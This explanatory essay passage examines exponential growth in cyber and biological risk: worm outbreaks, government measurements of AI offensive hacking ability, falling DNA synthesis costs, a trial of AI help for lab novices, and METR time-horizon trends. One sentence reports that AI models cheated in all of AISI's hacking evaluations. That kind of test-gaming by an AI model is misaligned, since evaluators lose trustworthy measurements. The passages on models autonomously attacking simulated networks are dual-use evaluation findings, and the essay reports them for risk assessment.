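The 8.5-second doubling time is uncertain. Moore and colleagues treated it as equivalent to each machine infecting 7 others per minute, which is one about every 8.5 seconds on average. But under random scanning, some machines infect another sooner, and their victims start scanning at once, so the total would double every 5.9 seconds. The scanning data suggest slower growth. Each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so if 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable, the doubling time was about 10 seconds.

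On any of these estimates, no human decision could have stopped the worm once it was spreading. Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many were blocking its traffic within an hour, but an hour is more than 400 times the worm's doubling time of 8.5 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, reports that even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so they relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread.

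The Slammer worm caused most of its harm through network congestion. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic contributed to canceled flights, cash machine failures and disruption to an emergency-call center in Bellevue, Washington.

### Code Red and the value of early patching

Code Red, which spread through Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, infected more machines than Slammer but took hours. It had to wait for replies from the addresses it tried, whereas Slammer was limited mainly by the speed of its victims' internet connections. The table draws on the Slammer studies and Moore and Shannon's *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (2001).

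| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | about 37 minutes | about 8.5 seconds |
| Machines infected | 359,104 | at least 74,856 |
| Time for sixteen doublings | 9.9 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| Growth during a one-hour delay | threefold | complete within minutes |
| Time since discovery of the flaw | about a month | about six months |
| What ended the spread | a built-in stop at midnight UTC, after growth had slowed | few vulnerable machines left, and congested networks |

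Administrators had time to respond to Code Red while it was spreading. During the day they repaired, restarted or isolated infected machines, which is one reason the number of infected machines fell below what a logistic model predicted. But the worm's author had also programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, and it would otherwise have infected more machines.

When Code Red returned on 1 August, a researcher tracking it told other network specialists in a message titled *Code Red growth stats* that it would probably not reach its July total. The researcher explained that many people had installed the fix, partly because of news coverage. About two weeks of warning was useful even though the worm doubled in about half an hour.

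By July 2002, six months before the Slammer outbreak, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited. If administrators had installed it on 90% of the vulnerable machines, infections would have doubled more slowly, every 85 seconds, and levelled off at about 7,500. The worm would still have reached most of those machines in under half an hour, too soon for most operators to react, but it would have infected a tenth as many.

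The outbreak was therefore mostly a failure to do routine maintenance. Installing a fix doesn't require understanding exponential growth, but an administrator who expects a worm to spread gradually may think there will be time to install it after the first reports. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had warned of much faster worms the year before, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). According to Bradner (2003), some readers were skeptical until Slammer proved the warning right. The skeptics may have misjudged exponential growth, or they may have doubted that anyone would build such a worm.

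Policymakers have to decide before an outbreak begins how to respond to a worm this fast. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against such worms must be automatic. But automatically blocking traffic can also cut off legitimate users. Slammer happened to use a network port that carried little other important traffic. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

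### Shai-Hulud

Worms can spread through shared code as well as by random scanning. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected packages on npm, a public registry where programmers download ready-made code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm could use that person's publishing rights to add itself to other packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that more than 500 packages had been compromised.

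GitHub, the company that runs npm, removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that matched the worm. Slammer had no central point that every copy had to pass through. The case supports Brown and Duguid's objection that nothing replicates on its own, since the worm depended on a registry whose owner could change the rules. But the 500 infected packages can't be compared directly with the 75,000 computers Slammer infected, because one popular package can be installed on thousands of computers.

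### The measured growth of AI hacking ability

Without a worm, a skilled attacker breaks into one network, works through it and moves on to the next. AI could make such attacks cheaper and more common even if it never copied itself, so the growth of its hacking ability matters separately from self-replication.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this ability with a stricter time horizon. It estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, rather than half the time. To determine task length, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

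In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

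Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research that tested ten security professionals for comparison. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an earlier, rougher analysis, combined five existing sets of tasks. Both studies used the 50% threshold.

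| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Rough analysis of five sets of tasks | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |

The two Lyptus figures show how much the estimate depends on the starting date. Averaging over a long period hides recent acceleration, but an estimate from a short period relies on few models, so any one of them could skew it. AISI tested for this by leaving out one model at a time, and its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

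An official who planned around the November figure would have expected an eightfold increase over two years, but the February rate would produce a 34-fold increase. SAGE's March 2020 estimate of Covid-19's doubling time could have misled ministers in the same way.

AISI's tasks can also no longer measure the full extent of Mythos Preview's ability. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 23 months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and AISI reported its first results for Mythos Preview about seven months later, in April 2026. Six tasks are too few to calculate a new doubling time, but they suggest that progress was much faster than the February trend.

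AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. This makes results comparable over time but understates what models can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the limit may also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models improve more when allowed to process more text. Cheating could instead inflate the results, and in July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

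### Claude Mythos Preview and the test that was supposed to last

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, which it calls a cyber range. Its first two ranges were a company network that took 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that took 7. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget grew by a given factor, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker with more money could therefore get further with the same model, though each gain would cost more than the last.

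In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on the simulated company network. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first to complete the simulated industrial attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Officials who wait for the next major release can miss such increases in ability between versions. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

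AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

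AISI's staff measure doubling times professionally, so exponential growth bias probably doesn't explain their mistake. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and progress still exceeded them. The test also made prediction harder, because a pass-or-fail result can hide steady progress until models suddenly pass. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed Zero Energy on every attempt.

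The result does not show that these models could break into any company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error let the models start with more internal access than AISI had intended. Real companies also tend to rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

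AI-assisted attacks already occur outside tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent targets. These examples provide little evidence of how fast the threat is growing. If the time horizon doubles, the number of successful attacks will not necessarily double, because it also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get a capable model and how well their targets defend themselves.

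### Whether malware modifies itself

Matheny's claim about self-modification fits worms less well than his claim about self-replication. Biological viruses mutate through copying errors, but computer programs normally copy themselves exactly. Some malicious programs rewrite parts of their code to avoid detection, but this changes their appearance more than their abilities. Substantial improvements have usually required someone to write a new version.

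The first version of the Code Red worm spread poorly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. The second version was identical except that each copy tried a different list. According to CAIDA, the internet research group that tracked the worm, this small change led to more than 359,000 infections. The programmer's change had an effect like that of a mutation that makes a virus more transmissible.

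AI could remove the need for a programmer. In the Zero Energy runs, the two OpenAI models adapted their attack to the target without human help. They tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. This falls short of full self-modification because the models did not change. An AI system that also copied itself to new machines would combine this adaptability with a worm's growth.

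### Whether defense keeps up

The main argument against alarm is that defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which accompanied an article written with the NCSC, says that AI can help defenders secure systems and detect threats better. AISI has also used advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the balance between them need not change, however short the doubling time.

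Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own systems before an attacker arrives, and a software company that finds a flaw can write one fix for all its customers. They can also get new models first if developers restrict access, but that lead is short. AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on hacking tasks as restricted models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the newer gap equals about one to one and a half doublings.

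Slammer illustrates the biggest obstacle for defenders, which is getting fixes installed. Tens of thousands of machines still lacked the fix six months after it was released. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but a hospital may still need weeks to test an update and find a safe time to restart its computers. If AI shortens the time attackers need but not the time it takes to install fixes, attackers gain even when both sides have equally good models. Haigh now advises organizations to find and deal with flaws within hours rather than days, advice he acknowledged was more urgent but not new.

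Matheny has said he is unsure whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. The evidence from 2026 does not settle the question, because the published tests measure attacks on networks without human defenders. AISI plans to add active defenses to its cyber ranges, which would compare attack and defense more directly. Those tests would still not measure how long real organizations take to install fixes.

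Officials also have to judge how quickly their own assessments go out of date. In May 2025 the NCSC published a forecast to 2027 that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective and efficient, and attacks more frequent and intense. The forecast got the direction right, but its wording fits both slow and very fast growth. Engadget reports that by December 2026 the NCSC was advising organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which would include its own forecast, even though that had another year to run.

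## The falling cost of making DNA

In a 2024 interview with WIRED, Matheny said that constructing a large virus would have cost close to $1 billion in 2002 and now cost less than $100,000, while vaccines had tripled in price. On those figures, the cost of the virus fell by a factor of 10,000 in 22 years, halving about every 20 months. Vaccine prices rose about 5% a year, a rate that doubles them every 14 years.

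These are round numbers, and Matheny has used the lower one for more than one claim. In a 2024 column in The Japan Times, he wrote that, with AI's help, developing a virus that could kill millions might cost less than $100,000, while a new vaccine or antiviral drug could cost billions. A halving time calculated from two estimates 22 years apart also doesn't show how prices changed in between, which would require prices recorded during that period.

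### Carlson's curves

Rob Carlson began collecting such prices in 2000, as a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, California. He wanted to know how fast people were getting better at reading DNA (sequencing) and writing it (synthesis). Few figures existed, so he phoned people for rough estimates and searched journal articles and technical notes. Others later named his graphs "Carlson curves."

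Some experts doubted the trend at first. Carlson (2022) recalls that a reviewer of his first paper on it, published in 2003, knew of no data suggesting that sequencing was improving exponentially. The physicist Freeman Dyson was also very skeptical of the early figures. The skeptics turned out to be wrong, but Carlson admits that the data were thin, so their doubts are not clear evidence of exponential growth bias.

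According to Carlson's figures, the price of gene synthesis (making gene-length DNA to order) fell from $8 per base, or letter of the genetic code, in 2002 to 2 cents in 2017. This 400-fold drop was not steady, but the price halved every 21 months on average, almost the same rate as Matheny's.

| Period | Price per base at start | Price per base at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2007 | $8.00 | $0.50 | 15 months |
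| 2007–2014 | $0.50 | $0.15 | 48 months |
| 2014–2017 | $0.15 | $0.02 | 12 months |
| 2002–2017 | $8.00 | $0.02 | 21 months |

The average of 21 months does not describe any of the three shorter periods. An analyst in 2007 who extended the trend of the previous five years would have predicted a price of about 1 cent in 2014, but the actual price was 15 cents. An analyst in 2014 who extended the slower trend would have predicted 9 cents for 2017, more than four times Carlson's figure.

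The close match with Matheny's halving time is also partly a coincidence. At the 2002 price of $8 per base, $1 billion would have bought 125 million bases, many times more than the largest known virus contains. Unless Matheny's $1 billion estimate was far too high, nearly all of it must have been for other expenses, such as skilled staff, equipment and failed attempts. The price of DNA fell 400-fold by 2017 and Matheny's total fell 10,000-fold by 2024, so most of the savings he describes cannot have come from cheaper DNA.

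The price of reading DNA fell much faster. In Carlson's table, it drops from 5 cents per base in 2003 to less than 0.0002 cents in 2012, halving about every 7 months. It then stays flat for two years before dropping exactly a thousandfold in a single year, which looks more like an error or a change of units than a real fall. Grant, writing in The Scientist, also reported a pause in the decline, when the cost of reading a human genome rose by 12%, to $6,618. Prices later fell again, to as little as €100 to €200 per genome, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*.

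### Why the price of writing DNA levelled off

The list price of synthetic genes has hardly changed in recent years. Twist Bioscience, an American company that makes DNA on silicon chips, charged 9 cents per base in 2018 for genes of 300 to 1,800 bases. *Synthetic biology products*, part of the company's 2020 prospectus, lists the same price, as does its current price list, *Analyze your gene sequences for manufacturability*. Twist charged 15 cents per base for long genes when it introduced genes of up to 5,000 bases, but its longest genes now cost at least 18 cents per base. A competitor, Elegen (2026), cut its lowest list price to 7 cents in January, the same price Twist charged in 2020 for genes that customers had to purify themselves.

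Inflation has made an unchanged price somewhat cheaper in real terms, but far more slowly than halving it every 20 months would. At that halving rate, Twist's 2018 price of 9 cents would have fallen to about a third of a cent by 2026.

These list prices are several times higher than Carlson's 2 cents for 2017. He warns that prices vary widely, partly because some suppliers sell below cost to attract other business. With Twist's list price instead, the halving time from 2002 to 2026 is about 44 months, more than twice Matheny's figure. An official could therefore get very different forecasts from two accurate sources, depending on whose price each one uses.

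A change of method probably explains much of the steep fall after 2014. Suppliers used to assemble most genes from short strands of DNA that they made in fairly large volumes, and the price of those strands only halved between 2006 and 2017. According to *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson's latest update, suppliers can now use strands made in tiny volumes on chips, at a small fraction of the cost. Once they have adopted the cheaper method, they need another new one to repeat the gain. Caltech researchers have invented a more accurate way to combine short strands into long sequences, which might start prices falling again.

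Carlson attributes the weak business mainly to limited demand. Better computer chips need more transistors, so demand for better devices kept funding further progress. A company designing a useful organism needs a lot of DNA while testing designs, but only one copy of the final sequence, because the organism then copies it. Demand for synthetic DNA has grown only about as fast as its price has fallen, and the industry's total revenue barely grew in the decade before 2022. Many suppliers went bankrupt or merged. Carlson thinks prices may sometimes rise as competition shrinks or the remaining suppliers stop selling at a loss.

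This makes the price of DNA a poor example of Matheny's claim that policymakers underestimate exponentials. Officials who expected slower progress after 2018 would have been right about list prices. They would also have had little data, because the best-known series depends on phone calls and interviews by one person, Carlson, who has said he would be delighted if someone with more resources built a better one. In the *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), Matheny made a similar request for regular intelligence assessments of synthetic biology that would cover investment, supply chains and the risk of misuse.

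### What happens after release

Matheny also told the columnist that a pathogen able to kill hundreds of millions of people would cost no more to create than one able to kill hundreds of thousands. This can be true because a pathogen, unlike a bomb, copies itself, so its maker pays only for the first few copies.

The price of DNA has no effect on how fast an outbreak spreads, so a virus built for $100,000 would infect people at the same rate if it had cost $1 billion. A government can take a year or two to respond to cheaper DNA without falling far behind, but it has only days to respond once someone releases a virus.

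*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a RAND paper on attack and defense in biology, points out that defenders have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the pathogen is copying itself. The RAND paper found that four of five asymmetries favor attackers. Matheny's comparison of a cheap virus with an expensive vaccine reflects two of them, speed and cost, but it leaves out sequencing, which has become much cheaper and lets health agencies identify a pathogen and follow its changes. Carlson's update describes a sequencing machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs only about an hour of a person's time to start each run.

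### How a virus modifies itself

Biological self-modification comes from mutation and selection, and requires no design or intent. A virus sometimes makes mistakes when it copies its genes. Most do nothing or harm the virus, but occasionally one helps it infect more people. The changed version then leaves more descendants than the others and gradually replaces them.

The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, which emerged in England in late 2020, is an example. Suppose restrictions have reduced the number of people each patient infects to 0.8, so the epidemic is shrinking. Under the same restrictions, a new variant that is 50% more transmissible would infect 1.2 people per patient, and its cases would grow. The table starts with 1,000 cases, 1% of them the new variant, and assumes each round of infection takes five days.

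| Time | Older virus | New variant | Total new cases per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 month | 260 | 30 | 290 |
| 2 months | 68 | 89 | 157 |
| 3 months | 18 | 266 | 284 |
| 4 months | 5 | 795 | 800 |

For two months, an official who saw only total cases would think the restrictions were working, because the total falls by 84% even as the new variant grows ninefold. Cases then rise to five times their low point by the end of the fourth month, although neither the restrictions nor people's behavior has changed. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the first two months would get both the speed and the direction of this later change wrong.

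Events in England were similar but messier. Cases fell in much of the country during the November lockdown but kept rising in parts of Kent. Scientists investigating why identified Alpha, which they could do because Britain was sequencing many virus samples. Case totals alone would not have shown them that a different variant was spreading.

Natural selection favors viruses that spread, and killing more people does not in itself help a virus spread, but human designers could have other aims. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024) argue in *The New Bioweapons* that decades of research have taught scientists how to change a virus's ability to spread, evade immunity and kill, and that biological technology, now aided by AI, has made it simpler than ever to produce diseases. These changes are also modifications, but people have to make them, so progress depends on their skill and the pace of research.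 Matheny's phrase "potentially self-modification" therefore describes Alpha much better than it describes laboratory work.

### Whether cheaper DNA creates more capable attackers

Cheaper materials increase the number of potential attackers only if cost was stopping them. A fall from $1 billion to $1 million would matter a great deal, because universities and companies could then afford a project that previously only states could. A further fall from $100,000 to $50,000 would make less difference, because few people with the training, laboratory and intention to cause a pandemic would give up for lack of $50,000.

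AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that more people are becoming able to engineer dangerous pathogens as gene synthesis gets cheaper and AI lowers technical barriers. It cites MIT professor Kevin Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide already have the skills to assemble a virus that could cause a pandemic. The number of people with these skills is a better measure of danger than the price of DNA, but a single estimate isn't enough to tell whether that number is growing by 5% or 50% a year.

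The historical record suggests that danger has not risen in proportion to falling costs. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* states that the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons have been declining sharply for nearly a century. Biological attacks have remained rare. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths, although its chemical attacks killed people.

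Many experts attribute this record to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working in a laboratory and cannot easily get from a book. In January 2026, Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange by saying that these experts had been right so far, but that their reassurance was "crumbling." He cited a test of practical troubleshooting in virology on which AI models scored 45%, while leading virologists, answering questions in their own specialties, scored 22%.

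If AI could supply the missing skill, cheap DNA would become much more dangerous. The test did not measure whether AI can do this, because answering a question about a failed experiment is different from helping a beginner carry out an experiment.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' filters for dangerous biological content turned off. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that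 together resembled the work of producing a virus but involved no dangerous virus.

The main outcome measured was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

AI helped more with some parts of the work than others. When the task was to keep cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as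 likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models had no effect. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does count against very large effects, at least for the models and beginners tested.

Completion rates in both groups were lower than Hong and colleagues, or the forecasters they surveyed separately, had expected. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. The forecasters, who were subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers and forecasters both expected AI to at least double the success rate. People who study this risk professionally had overestimated how much AI would help, much as most Ebola modelers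 overestimated the epidemic in 2014.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Videos can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. The heaviest AI users did no better at growing cells than the lightest.

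### What newer models may change

The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old. Two of the companies released new models during the trial, which was published nearly six months after its last session. Any trial of this size will describe models that developers have already replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do.

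Better models could remove some of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues found. In the task of designing and assembling DNA, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, participants with AI were no more likely to order the right supplies, though they ordered them sooner. The models' mistakes were errors of knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers note that newer tools built for biology make fewer of them. Fixing clumsy technique may instead take better ways of demonstrating the work, or machines to do it.

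Higher test scores would not show whether AI models give beginners more help with lab work. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on biology tests, including the virology test that Wiblin cites, and beginners still got little measurable benefit from using them. If scores doubled again, the completion rate might not change if beginners are limited by their manual skill. It could also rise suddenly if the advice became reliable enough for people who cannot tell good advice from bad.

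People with more training may benefit from AI first, because they can recognize a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Wiblin also mentions Anthropic research in which AI improved the performance of biologists with doctorates on weapons-relevant tasks, and the improvement grew with each new generation of models. If that pattern holds, AI will make Esvelt's 30,000 people more capable before it adds many beginners to the group, an effect that a trial limited to novices would not measure.

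The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with supplies on hand, and they practiced the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. An attacker would have to obtain the materials, which gives governments a chance to intervene however good AI becomes.

AEI recommends requiring all suppliers to screen DNA orders to the same standard. Carlson's account of the industry helps explain why the standard should be uniform. Suppliers that barely cover their costs have a reason to skip checks that their competitors don't make, and the cost of checking an order takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. American companies have about 55% of the world market, according to AEI, so a US rule alone would leave close to half of it uncovered. Screening has to happen before anyone releases a pathogen, because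 a released pathogen copies its own DNA.

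## The measured growth of AI abilities

The growth of AI abilities is better documented than the price of DNA, which Carlson had to track by phoning people. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, runs experiments to measure AI abilities. On its tests, the time horizon of the leading models has grown exponentially since 2019. By 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models could not do, so the models' abilities became hard to measure just as growth seemed to be speeding up.

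### How METR measures the time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

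METR then hired professionals with an average of about five years of experience to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts). The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model attempted every task about eight times.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a falling curve to each model's results:

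p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the difference in brackets is zero, so p is 50%. Finally, the researchers plot the leading models' time horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

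OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, which for o3 would mean about 22 minutes. If the curve held at higher success rates, o3 would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute, though METR has too few tasks to check this. But the horizon grew at nearly the same rate at both levels of success, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%.

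A model with a two-hour time horizon is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes them faster than people do. Its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

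### Seven months or four

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version of METR's paper added o3, whose horizon of 110 minutes was 3,300 times GPT-2's 2 seconds, or nearly 12 doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 11 in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 64. The two doubling times are easy to confuse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven.

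METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates using 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. The table shows how much the estimates depend on the starting year, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 paper, since 2019 | 207 days (166–240) | 12-fold (8–21) |
| January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
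| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 48-fold (23–113) |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the tests. When METR switched to the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The switch alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although both figures were based on mostly the same models.

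*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* identifies another distortion. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between late 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes the trend since 2024 look too steep. But this can't explain the later growth from a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later.

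Other tests show similar growth rates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on machine-learning tasks, using AI estimates of how long the tasks would take people. AISI's estimate for hacking is 4.7 months.

### How reliable the measurements are

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR uses unrealistic tasks and timed a small, biased sample of people. METR also ignores failed attempts when it sets a task's length, although people failed about half their attempts at the longer tasks.

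These problems affect the time horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes every time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they double. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

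A more serious problem is the shortage of long tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take 16 months. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours, METR warned that measurements above that level were unreliable.

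METR has since added harder tasks. It published its latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at programming.

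An official planning two years ahead should therefore use a range. Even if the trend since 2023 continues, the 131-day estimate allows for between 23-fold and 113-fold growth.

### Whether growth has started to slow

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. On that curve, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, months before the paper appeared.

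By mean squared error, the S-curve fits about 12 times better than METR's exponential, but Ge and his coauthors acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. Errors are measured in absolute time, so a ten-minute error counts as much for a model with a two-second horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon. Models released before mid-2024, whose horizons were mostly under ten minutes, therefore barely influence the result. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight.

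Newer models provide a better test of the simple S-curve, and they proved it wrong within months. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The models released on either side of that point, 6 June 2025, were o3 and Grok 4. They had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in the original data, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. In December 2025, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the same tasks, though with a range of about 2 to 21 hours, and the paper's data did not include it. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview about 16. METR measured these two on its newer tasks, which raised its estimates for 2025 models by 7 to 55%, but even a ceiling 55% higher would be only about six hours.

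The paper also models ability as the product of two technologies: the basic language model and reasoning, which means training models to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each follows its own S-curve, with a fitted turning point of November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

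This forecast was also too low. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 passed that in February. METR's original trend was too low for the same reason.

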